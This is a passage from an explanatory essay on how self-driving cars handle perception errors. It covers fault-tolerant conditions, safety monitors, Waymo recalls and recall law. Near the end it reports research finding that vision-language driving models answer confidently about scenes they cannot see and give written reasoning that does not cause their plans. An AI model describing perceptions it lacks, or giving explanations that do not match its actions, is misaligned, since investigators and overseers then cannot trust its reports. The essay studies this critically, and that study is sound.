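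A cheaper option is to run two different algorithms on the same images. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) recommends combining software that recognises objects with software that reconstructs the scene from geometry. The two are likely to make different mistakes, but the paper acknowledges that they will probably share a video feed. Glare that washes out the image would then cause both to miss a pedestrian.

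More sensors also can't correct an error that the software makes after combining their data. In Tempe, both radar and lidar detected Elaine Herzberg, but the system still failed to predict that she would cross the road.

### Conditions that tolerate individual errors

Planners often have to check a condition before a risky manoeuvre, such as whether the oncoming lane is clear before swerving into it. Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues prove in *Safer Than Perception* (2023) that the car can misjudge such a condition much less often than it misjudges the individual objects involved. In a sequel with the same title, Fränzle and Hein (2024) look for the wording of the condition that best tolerates errors.

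Their method uses the fact that two conditions can be equivalent when perception is right but give different results when it is wrong. In one example, the software divides the road just ahead into 15 cells and classifies each as occupied or empty. Any flat obstacle that matters covers exactly six cells, so the conditions "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are true in exactly the same real situations.

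Suppose the classifier recognises an occupied cell 85% of the time and wrongly reports an empty cell as occupied 20% of the time, independently for each cell. If one occupied cell is enough, an empty road causes a false alarm unless the classifier gets all 15 cells right:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 96.5%

To miss a real obstacle, the software has to miss all six of its cells and make no false detection in the other nine:

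0.15⁶ × 0.8⁹ = 0.00015%

Requiring more cells reduces false alarms but increases misses:

| Occupied cells required | False alarms on an empty road | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.00015% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

(Fränzle and Hein print a miss rate of 0.06% for two cells, but their formula gives 0.006%.)

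With five cells, both error rates are lower than the classifier's rates for a single cell, 20% and 15%. The improvement comes entirely from how the condition is worded.

Which error is worse depends on the manoeuvre. A false alarm could kill someone if the condition makes the car swerve into the oncoming lane, but a miss is usually worse if it makes the car brake. Fränzle and Hein set a limit on false alarms and use an optimisation program to find the equivalent condition that detects the most real cases within that limit. The basic version becomes impractical with much more than 20 cells. They describe a shortcut for larger grids but had not finished programming it and report no experiments.

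The gain also depends on errors being independent between cells. A patch of fresh tar that looks like an obstacle may cause the classifier to err in every cell at once. If all cells were always right or wrong together, the false alarm rate would be 20% and the miss rate 15%, however many cells the condition required. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that errors in neighbouring cells will be related, but they expect similar benefits. They also expect the results to improve exponentially on finer grids. The second expectation seems optimistic, because dividing a cell into 100 smaller ones doesn't give the car 100 independent observations of the road.

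Long conditions are also a problem because small error rates add up. In the paper's example of a car going around an obstacle, the test for a clear oncoming lane combines 635 statements about whether a car, motorcycle or pedestrian is in a particular cell. Even if each statement had a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, independent errors would make an empty lane look occupied 47% of the time. Requiring several cells to look occupied before the lane counts as occupied would fix this, but it would also make the car more likely to overlook a motorcycle.

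### Wider margins for uncertain estimates

A planner can also allow for error by leaving more space when its information is poor, as in the risk limit that Bernhard and colleagues tested in simulation.

The earlier example of two cars travelling at 20 m/s shows how much extra space this takes. The required gap is 43.2 metres if the estimated speed of the lead vehicle is exactly right. The table gives the required gap if the error in that estimate follows a bell curve, for two values of its standard deviation (the typical size of the error).

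| Accepted risk that the gap is too small | Typical error 1 m/s | Typical error 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.3 m | 51.8 m |
| 1% | 48.6 m | 57.6 m |
| 0.1% | 50.3 m | 61.0 m |
| 1 in a million | 53.6 m | 66.1 m |

When the speed estimate is good, reducing the risk from 10% to one in a million adds only about 7 metres to the gap. But the risk is that low only if the errors follow the bell curve. If the software believes a broken-down vehicle is moving at 20 m/s, the car needs a gap of 68.2 metres. Under a bell curve with a typical error of 1 m/s, such a mistake is practically impossible, so even the most cautious setting leaves the car almost 15 metres too close. The planner needs a separate probability for gross errors, which is the hardest kind to estimate.

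Planners can also allow for objects that no sensor has detected, if the car can identify which areas its sensors can't see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the car to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any reasonable speed. A car entering a main road past a building must therefore approach slowly enough to cope with traffic it can't yet detect.

The car can guard only against reasonable possibilities. If it had to allow for traffic at any speed, it could never enter the main road. If it had to assume that a stopped vehicle might be hidden behind the one it is following, it would need a 45-metre gap at 30 m/s, even with very strong brakes and an instant response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that drivers often leave much less. They therefore let the car assume that other drivers keep a safe distance, and that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't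 suddenly run into the road. The assumption about pedestrians keeps traffic moving, but some children do run out.

This approach doesn't help when the software overlooks someone in plain view, because it then has no reason to treat that spot as hidden.

### Training perception on the consequences of its errors

Developers usually train a detector to match the labels on images, without considering how the car will use its output. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that a sensing failure is meaningful only if it would make the car break its safety rules. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to training.

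Fan and colleagues connected a detector to a simulated car whose controller brakes and accelerates but doesn't steer. They scored each drive on four rules. The car must not collide, must keep enough distance, must not brake needlessly and must keep moving when the road is clear. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the controller breaks none of these rules if it receives the true objects instead of the detector's output, so they can attribute violations mainly to the detector.

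During training, the detector processes images while the car drives for 100 steps of a tenth of a second. If a wrong detection leads to a violation, the training program replaces it with the right answer. It weights the correction more heavily the more severe the violation is, so mistakes that lead to a fast collision change the detector most.

Fan and colleagues compared this with training on detection accuracy alone, and with a mixture of the two. They trained all three versions in clear weather and tested them on a new map, with and without fog. Lower scores are better.

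| Training | Total violations, clear | Total violations, fog | Collision score, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 303.6 |
| Safety rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 47.4 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 86.1 |

In fog, training on the safety rules also reduced the score for needless braking from 2.4 to zero. The detector's accuracy for objects ahead in the car's own lane rose from 25% to 63%, so it did not simply become more cautious, which would have exchanged one error for the other.

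The results are promising, but a 73% lower total doesn't mean 73% fewer collisions, because the total adds squared speeds to metres of missing distance. Fan and colleagues also report no margin of error. In fog, accuracy rose from 5% to 40% for the other objects, which the rules gave the detector no reason to concentrate on, so some of the advantage may come from an unusually weak comparison model.

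The choice of rules limits what the detector learns. These rules count only objects ahead in the car's own lane, so a pedestrian approaching from the side has no priority until she enters it. In Tempe, the detector would have prioritized the pedestrian far too late.

### Monitors that check the system while it drives

A run-time monitor checks for signs that the main system is making a mistake. One kind checks the quality of the sensor data. Molloy and McDermid suggest monitoring the noise in the light that returns to a lidar, because changes in that noise can reveal rain or fog. The car could then slow down or rely more on another sensor. Tesla's degradation detection has a similar purpose, but it leaves a human driver to deal with the problem.

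Simple checks for impossible values are useful too. A forward-facing radar can't measure a negative distance to the vehicle ahead, so software should reject such a reading. Molloy and McDermid cite a medical device that killed two people partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

The second kind of monitor uses its own sensors to observe the road. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes one on a research vehicle in Munich. The main computer plans a path using a lidar on the roof, a camera and radar. A separate small computer has its own lidar, low on the front of the car, and can operate the brakes. It receives the planned path and checks whether a relevant object is in the way. If so, it sends a warning or applies the brakes.

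The low lidar covers an area close to the car that the roof lidar misses. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car's lidars could hardly detect the pedestrian the car had hit, because she was so low and close. A sensor near the ground might have stopped the car from pulling over with her underneath, but only if the monitor could also have kept it from moving again.

The Munich monitor doesn't have to rely on the main system's list of objects, so it is a more independent check than software that only reviews that list. But it depends on the planned path, and the same fog can impair both its lidar and the one on the roof.

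Every monitor also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the sensor data is unreliable 0.1% of the time, and a monitor detects 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm 1% of the time when the data is good. The share of alarms that are justified is

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8%

Eleven out of twelve alarms would be false, even though the monitor sounds accurate. This may be acceptable if each alarm only slows the car slightly, but not if it makes the car stop on a highway.

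### Asking how each output could be wrong

A monitor can only check for errors that somebody has thought of. To help people think of perception errors, Molloy and McDermid offer ten prompts adapted from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In this method from the chemical industry, engineers ask what would happen if, say, a pipe carried more or less than it should.

Analysts apply each prompt, or guideword, to each output of the perception system. They record what could go wrong on different kinds of road, what might cause it, and what the design must do about it. These are some of the results for a cruise control that uses radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead:

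| Guideword | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| More | distance too large | the car gets too close |
| Less | distance too small | the car leaves a large gap and another vehicle cuts in |
| Not | no distance | the cruise control doesn't work, and the car may crash |
| Intermittent | distance comes and goes | the car drives erratically |
| Reverse | distance is negative | physically impossible, so the software should reject it |

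When applied to labels, the guideword "Intermittent" includes a classification that changes from image to image, as in Tempe. An analyst at Uber who used it would have had to ask what the software does when a label changes. To see the danger, the analyst would also have needed to know that the software discarded the object's past positions. Molloy and McDermid stress that the method requires such knowledge of the system.

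The quality of the analysis depends on the people who do it. In their table for an automatic emergency brake, Molloy and McDermid write that the brake will act too early if the reported distance is too large, and too late if it is too small. This is backwards, and it contradicts their own table for cruise control. An engineer who relied on it would treat an overestimated distance, which makes the car brake too late, as a mere annoyance.

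The 2022 paper on the guideword method answers the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway by pointing out that cars on the road have them. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that guidewords would have found those problems. When the paper was published, the method was still being tried on a small delivery robot to gather first feedback. The analysis also takes one type of sensor at a time and leaves common-cause failures, the main weakness of redundancy, for later work.

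### The cost of needless braking

A car that is cautious about objects it is unsure of will sometimes brake for nothing, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency had received 354 complaints over the previous nine months about cars that braked unexpectedly while using driver assistance, often repeatedly on the same trip. It knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time.

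That is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it is a poor measure of how often the cars braked needlessly. Most drivers don't write to a regulator, and a few may have complained about braking that had a good reason. Tesla was dropping radar from its cars in the same period. The timing suggests a link, but we can't tell from complaints alone whether dropping radar caused the needless braking.

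A designer can make phantom braking rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, but the car will then miss more obstacles. In the example with the 15 cells, suppose a car makes 10,000 checks and an obstacle is present in 100 of them. As before, needless braking counts as 10 units of harm. The last two columns give the total harm if hitting an obstacle counts as 1,000 or 10,000 units.

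| Cells required | Obstacles hit | Needless braking | Harm (1,000 per hit) | Harm (10,000 per hit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 9,552 | 95,500 | 95,500 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 8,245 | 82,500 | 82,500 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 5,960 | 59,700 | 60,500 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3,483 | 35,700 | **43,100** |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1,626 | **20,900** | 62,400 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 604 | 22,700 | 172,500 |

The best threshold is five cells in the first case and four in the second. A real classifier would have to be far better than this one, but its designer would face the same kind of choice. To reduce both errors, the designer needs better information or a condition that makes better use of the existing information.

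Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that needless braking does more harm when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the first brakes at 8 m/s² for an object that isn't there. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver behind can respond just as late, brake at 4 m/s² and stay more than 6 metres away.

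This suggests braking gently while the software checks whether an object is real. Uber's system instead withheld braking for a second while it checked. At 20 m/s, a car that waits a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during that second, it needs less than 37 metres. If the object turns out to be a phantom, the car has slowed by only 3 m/s.

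## Whether the fault lies in the input or in the specification

When a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone, engineers can disagree about whether its decision rules were correct. Some might argue that the rules were right and the input was wrong. Others might argue that the rules were incomplete from the start because they made no allowance for faulty input, which the designers knew would sometimes occur. Either better perception or a better rule would probably have prevented the harm in most of the collisions described so far, so both views have some support.

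### Two ideas of a correct rule

In *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), Ortega, Maini and the safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind separate problems of specification from problems of robustness, and distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, even if nobody could write it down in full. The design specification is what they use to build the system, such as a set of rules or a scoring function. The revealed specification best describes what the system does. For a driverless taxi, the ideal might be to carry people promptly without hurting anyone. The design might include the rule "brake for pedestrians", and the revealed specification might turn out to be "brake for anything the classifier labels a pedestrian".

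Robustness, in their account, means that a system stays within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Fog, stickers on a stop sign and a pedestrian in an unusual coat all test robustness. The rule "brake for pedestrians" is still right if the car fails such a test.

The main argument for separating input faults from specification faults is that they need different repairs. A better camera won't fix rules that omit people in wheelchairs, and adding wheelchairs to the rules won't help when glare hides a wheelchair user from the camera. The separation also keeps the rules short enough for people to check. A rule that listed every way perception might go wrong would be about as complicated as perception itself.

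DeepMind's definitions don't sharply separate faulty input from faulty specification. They define a specification problem as a mismatch between the ideal and the revealed specification, even when the design was what the designers wanted. A car that should brake for pedestrians but hits one has such a mismatch, even if faulty input caused the crash.

The opposing view, that the fault lies in the specification, has a longer history in safety engineering. ISO 21448, the standard for systems that can cause harm without a fault, uses the term "insufficiency of specification" for a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in certain circumstances. Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the underlying theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Every controller, human or automatic, has a model of the process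 it controls, and many accidents happen because that model no longer matches the real process. She also argues that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, and the software took this to mean that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the engines while it was still well above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, so the legs had not failed. The software also responded to the signal as its requirements specified. The designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

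The false signal was normal, and a few more lines in the requirements would have dealt with it. Someone who separates specification from robustness could truthfully say that the rule "shut down the engines after landing" was correct and the input was false, but that would be an odd conclusion to draw from the loss.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace the gap to complicated and unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, a human driver told to stop for pedestrians knows without being told to slow down when the sun is blinding, but a machine's developers have to provide for this.

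The earlier example of a probable signpost that might be a pedestrian also supports this view. The best action there was to ease off and look again, but a specification that covers only how to respond to what is actually on the road would never call for that. The designers also have to specify what the car should do when it is unsure, or at least how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Under this view, every accident can be called a specification failure, because after any collision someone can write the requirement that was missing, such as "keep clear of pickup trucks that are being towed backwards at an angle". If no specification could ever be complete, calling one incomplete is not very informative. ISO 21448 partly avoids this problem by listing performance limits, such as a sensor's short range, separately from gaps in the specification.

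Part of the disagreement is about what people mean by a specification. A target such as "at most one injury crash per ten million miles" covers perception errors because it includes injury crashes from any cause, but a rule such as "brake for pedestrians" doesn't cover them. A company can therefore completely specify the results it wants without completely specifying how the car should behave.

### A test with two questions

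Two questions about a particular crash can make the dispute more concrete. Both use the planner's rule π, the true state s and the world model's estimate ŝ.

- If the planner had received s instead of ŝ, would the same rule have avoided the harm?
- If the planner had received the same wrong ŝ, would a different but reasonable rule have avoided the harm?

The answers show which repair would have been enough:

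| | A better rule would have avoided the harm | A better rule would not have |
|---|---|---|
| **True input would have avoided the harm** | either repair is enough | only better perception is enough |
| **True input would not have** | only a better rule is enough | both need repair, or nobody could have avoided the crash |

The alternative rule must be reasonable, because a rule that never lets the car move would prevent every collision. A reasonable rule uses only the information the car had at the time and works acceptably in all the other situations that would look the same to the car. Suppose the car is approaching a pedestrian. If the software puts the chance that the object is a pedestrian at 5%, a rule that brakes is reasonable. If it puts the chance at one in a million, a rule that brakes would also stop the car for almost every signpost in the city, so the better repair is to perception.

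Applied to the earlier cases, the test gives these results:

| Case | With true input | With the same wrong input |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | The car might still have crashed, because Tesla hadn't designed the system for crossing trucks. | No braking rule could respond to a truck the system hadn't identified, but keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would have helped. |
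| Tesla, crashes in glare, fog and dust | The cars would probably have slowed for what was ahead. | Slowing down or warning the driver earlier could have prevented some of the crashes. |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | The car might have braked early, but in an emergency it would still have waited a second. | Keeping the pedestrian's past positions would probably have revealed that she was crossing. |
| Cruise, bus, 2023 | The car would have stopped in time. | Relying on the measured speed of the bus's rear section would have been enough. |
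| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | The cars would probably have kept clear. | A wider gap around a vehicle at an odd angle might have been enough, but this is uncertain. |
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | The car would have stayed where it was. | The car should have waited, because it had hit a possible person and lost track of them. |

The towed pickup comes closest to a case of correct rules and faulty input. In most of the other cases, correcting either the input or the rules would have helped considerably.

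This pattern may partly reflect hindsight. Once we know what happened, it is easy to think of a rule that would have prevented it, but much harder to check how that rule would perform across many ordinary situations. A company could check by replaying its recorded drives with the new rule, but outsiders rarely have the recordings.

Where the fault lies also depends on which data counts as the input. In the Tempe crash, the rule that discarded the pedestrian's past positions was part of the tracking software. An engineer who treats the tracker's output as the input would blame perception, while one who treats the lidar data as the input would blame the specification.

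### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's recall over school buses is an unusually clear example of a wrong prediction combining with a questionable rule. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove off too early.

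Waymo explains the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature to keep them out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way.

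If the prediction had been right, the car would have stayed stopped, as it did before the August release. But the rule was also flawed, because even a car that really is in the way of a school bus should not drive past it while children may be crossing. Waymo changed the rule so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus. This repair is more robust than correcting the prediction, because it should work even if the prediction is wrong again. The release with this repair also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways.

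Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the error. It finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, and in December it recalled the old software, which had run on 3,067 vehicles.

The cars continued to pass school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

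The update may have reduced the number of incidents per week even if most of them came after it. The recalled behaviour lasted about eight weeks from the first known incident, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If, for example, there were 40 incidents in those eight weeks and 60 in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed, 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to 1.7. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per car would have fallen even further. The later incidents do show that something still makes the cars pass school buses.

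At least one of them had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

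The planner's false input in this case came from a person, and the car would presumably have waited if that person had answered correctly. The software had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and ask, so a more cautious rule could have made it ask a second agent or wait a little longer after the wrong answer. But the software needs to accept a "No" at some point, or a car could wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with faulty lights. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus while it was stopped.

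Flooded roads seem to be the opposite case, in which the car perceived the danger but made the wrong decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The rule may not be the only cause. The car had detected only that the road *might* be impassable, and if the software had known that it was, the same rule might have made the car stop. The filing doesn't include enough detail to tell. It is still fair to blame the rule, because stopping for water that may be too deep delays the trip by a few minutes, while a car that drives into it can go out of control.

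### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls are harder to classify. The first, in June 2026, covered the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. In its filing, Waymo said vehicles had entered construction zones because they gave other hazards too much priority "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

Waymo's filing attributes six of the 13 entries to recognition. In these entries, one from 11 April and five from 19 April, all around Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". For the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, Waymo repeated the "and/or", which leaves the cause open.

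If a car failed to recognise the lane closure, its world model contained an open lane, and the right input would probably have kept it out. If it recognised the closure but gave more weight to avoiding another hazard, its world model was good enough and its priorities were wrong. Both can be true of a single car. A car that detected the closure with only moderate confidence could reasonably have given priority to avoiding a nearby truck.

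The Bay Area entries also show that "recognise" can mean two things. The cars got in by driving between the cones that closed the lane, so they had probably detected the cones as objects, but they may not have recognised that a row of cones means a closed lane. Some engineers would put the conclusion that the lane is closed under perception, because it concerns what the road is like, while others would put it under decision-making, because it concerns where the car is allowed to go.

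Waymo's remedy addressed both the input and the specification. When it first filed the recall, Waymo promised software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were in one. The amended filing of 2 July lists improved recognition, a higher priority for construction zones and a lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in one. Leveson and Burton would want a rule like the lower speed, since it reduces the danger even if recognition stays imperfect. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned construction, which can keep a car away from a closed lane without relying on its sensors.

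Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and all of its driverless cars had the new software four days later. Its cars still entered closed lanes 11 more times in October and November. Three of these entries were on U.S. Route 101 near San Francisco, and they count against the update Waymo released on 6 November only if they happened after it. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to 5 November, but Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 9 November. The later date seems right, since a report of 17 November places the entries in the previous week.

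According to the same report, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and a car that seemed to try to get around a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic. It had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after the entries in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

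Waymo then halted its freeway service and filed its second freeway recall on 19 November. Wilkins quotes a description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and links it to the federal filing. The June wording had "and/or" where this one has "and", but it is still unclear from the phrase whether the cars failed to avoid the lanes *because* they hadn't recognised them.

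The later entries show that the June repair wasn't sufficient, though Waymo had changed both recognition and priorities. They don't show which change was inadequate. We also can't conclude that the repair made no difference, because the number of entries means little without the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

Also on 19 November, Waymo filed another recall involving gaps in both perception and the rules. It concerns intersections where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The sensors couldn't have detected the officer at that moment, but an officer's signal to stop still applies while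 the officer is hidden, so the car needed a rule to keep following it.

### When one network both sees and decides

The two-question test works only if engineers can replace the list of objects that perception passes to the planner, and some newer designs have no point between the two where this can be done.

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in sensor data, the route and the car's own speed, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Developers typically train it on recordings of human driving, adjusting the whole network to reduce the difference between its path and the one the human took. This training does not require the network to represent pedestrians, although many designs also have it output a list of objects, partly because this helps with training.

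Vision-language models are trained on vast numbers of images and texts before they learn to drive, so they may correctly interpret a flooded road or a police officer's hand signal even if the driving data contained no examples. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a research model from Waymo, builds on Google's Gemini. It receives camera images, along with the route and the car's past positions as text, and outputs the car's future positions as text. In its original form it could process only a few images at a time and used neither lidar nor radar. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also generates a written explanation of what the car should do and why before it outputs the path.

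Suppose such a network lists a pedestrian among the objects it detects, but the car hits the pedestrian anyway. In a system with separate stages, this would be strong evidence that the planner was at fault. It isn't strong evidence here, because the list is a separate output of the network, and the part that chooses the path may rely on internal signals that have little to do with the list.

Engineers can test whether the input was at fault by changing what goes into the network. If a car hit a pedestrian in glare, engineers can recreate the scene without the glare and run the network again. If the car then brakes, the poor image contributed to the crash; if it doesn't, the network fails even with a clear view. They can also show the original images to a careful driver or a different system to see whether either would have slowed down. These experiments separate the information in the sensor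 data from what the network does with it. They can't show whether the network failed to recognise the pedestrian or recognised them but gave them too little weight. To find out, researchers would have to work out what the network's internal signals represent, and in some cases there may be no clear boundary between recognising and weighting.

When a single network learns to drive from recordings, the closest thing to a design specification is the training data together with the scoring method. If the recordings contain few people driving cautiously in glare, the network may never learn to do so. This is both a gap in the specification and a lack of robustness, and more recordings of cautious driving would address both. With a separate planner, by contrast, designers can change a rule without retraining perception.

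#### Answers without images

If a model can explain its decisions in words, asking it what it detected seems an easy way to find out whether the input was at fault. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested how far we can trust such answers. It introduced a benchmark, DriveBench, and used it to put 20,498 questions about driving scenes to 12 vision-language models. The questions covered perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour, and the models answered them with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, and with no images.

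The models often gave plausible answers when the images were badly degraded or missing. They seemed to draw on general knowledge and on hints in the wording of the question. The danger is the same as when a blinded camera produces an empty list of objects, but it is harder to notice because a fluent description of a road gives no sign that the model lacked a usable image.

Standard scores hid much of the problem, partly because some answers are far more common than others in driving data. If a car goes straight ahead in 80% of scenes, a model that always answers "straight ahead" scores 80% without using the image. Xie and colleagues also found that the models had some ability to recognise that an image was degraded, which designers could use to make them more cautious.

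DriveBench is limited as evidence about cars because it tests answers to questions rather than driving, and most of the models it tested were general-purpose. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much more capable, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful because removing the images is a simple way to check whether any model's answers depend on them.

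Zhai, Feng and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) that a driving model can do well on a planning test without seeing the road. They trained a small network on only the car's own recent motion and a simple route command, with no camera or lidar data. It predicted the recorded car's path about as well as models that used cameras. This reflects the test more than the models, because a car's motion over the next three seconds usually resembles its motion over the last few. A good score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model perceives the road.

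In a later paper, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation influences its driving. They trained models to write out their reasoning and then plan a path. Removing the information about the car's own motion and its route made the plans much worse, but removing the reasoning hardly changed them. They suggest that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training and didn't produce the plan. If so, an investigator who reads "pedestrian ahead, slowing down" in a log learns little about why the car acted as it did.

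Developers can train a model to make its reasoning match its actions more closely. Nvidia reports that further training of Alpamayo-R1 with rewards improved this consistency by 37%. Consistency makes an explanation more useful, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the action, because a model could learn to choose a path first and then produce an explanation that fits it.

### What the law requires

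US recall law doesn't require anyone to decide which stage failed. A manufacturer must recall a vehicle or equipment that doesn't meet a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Under the law, a defect can be in performance as well as in parts or materials. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from a record of failures alone, without identifying the engineering cause. NHTSA confirmed in 2016 guidance that its authority over defects extends to automated driving technology and its software.

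Waymo's filings reflect this. Waymo did not answer the federal form's question about the cause of the defect in the recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, or in an earlier recall after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The filing for that earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object "or" how it responded. NHTSA's own descriptions also concentrate on behaviour. In a letter acknowledging the June freeway recall, NHTSA (2026) described software that may let a vehicle enter a closed construction zone. The agency's first school bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed the problem as traffic safety violations.

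Restricting where its cars drive lets a company act before it understands the error. On the day its car drove into the flood, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, although it had no final remedy. Neither that measure nor the November freeway halt depends on knowing whether perception or the planner was at fault.

"And/or" may accurately summarize 13 incidents with different causes, but it doesn't let outsiders judge whether a repair addresses the cause. It gives a regulator little basis for predicting whether better recognition or new priorities will keep the cars out of construction zones. NHTSA asks for more information at later stages. After the flood recall, it told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy. In the school bus query, it is now examining causes, a year after Waymo completed the update.

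European law also focuses on the result. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who slow down when they can't see. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court can presume one if it is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult. Someone hit by a driverless car therefore may not have to show whether the car failed to detect them or detected them and drove on.
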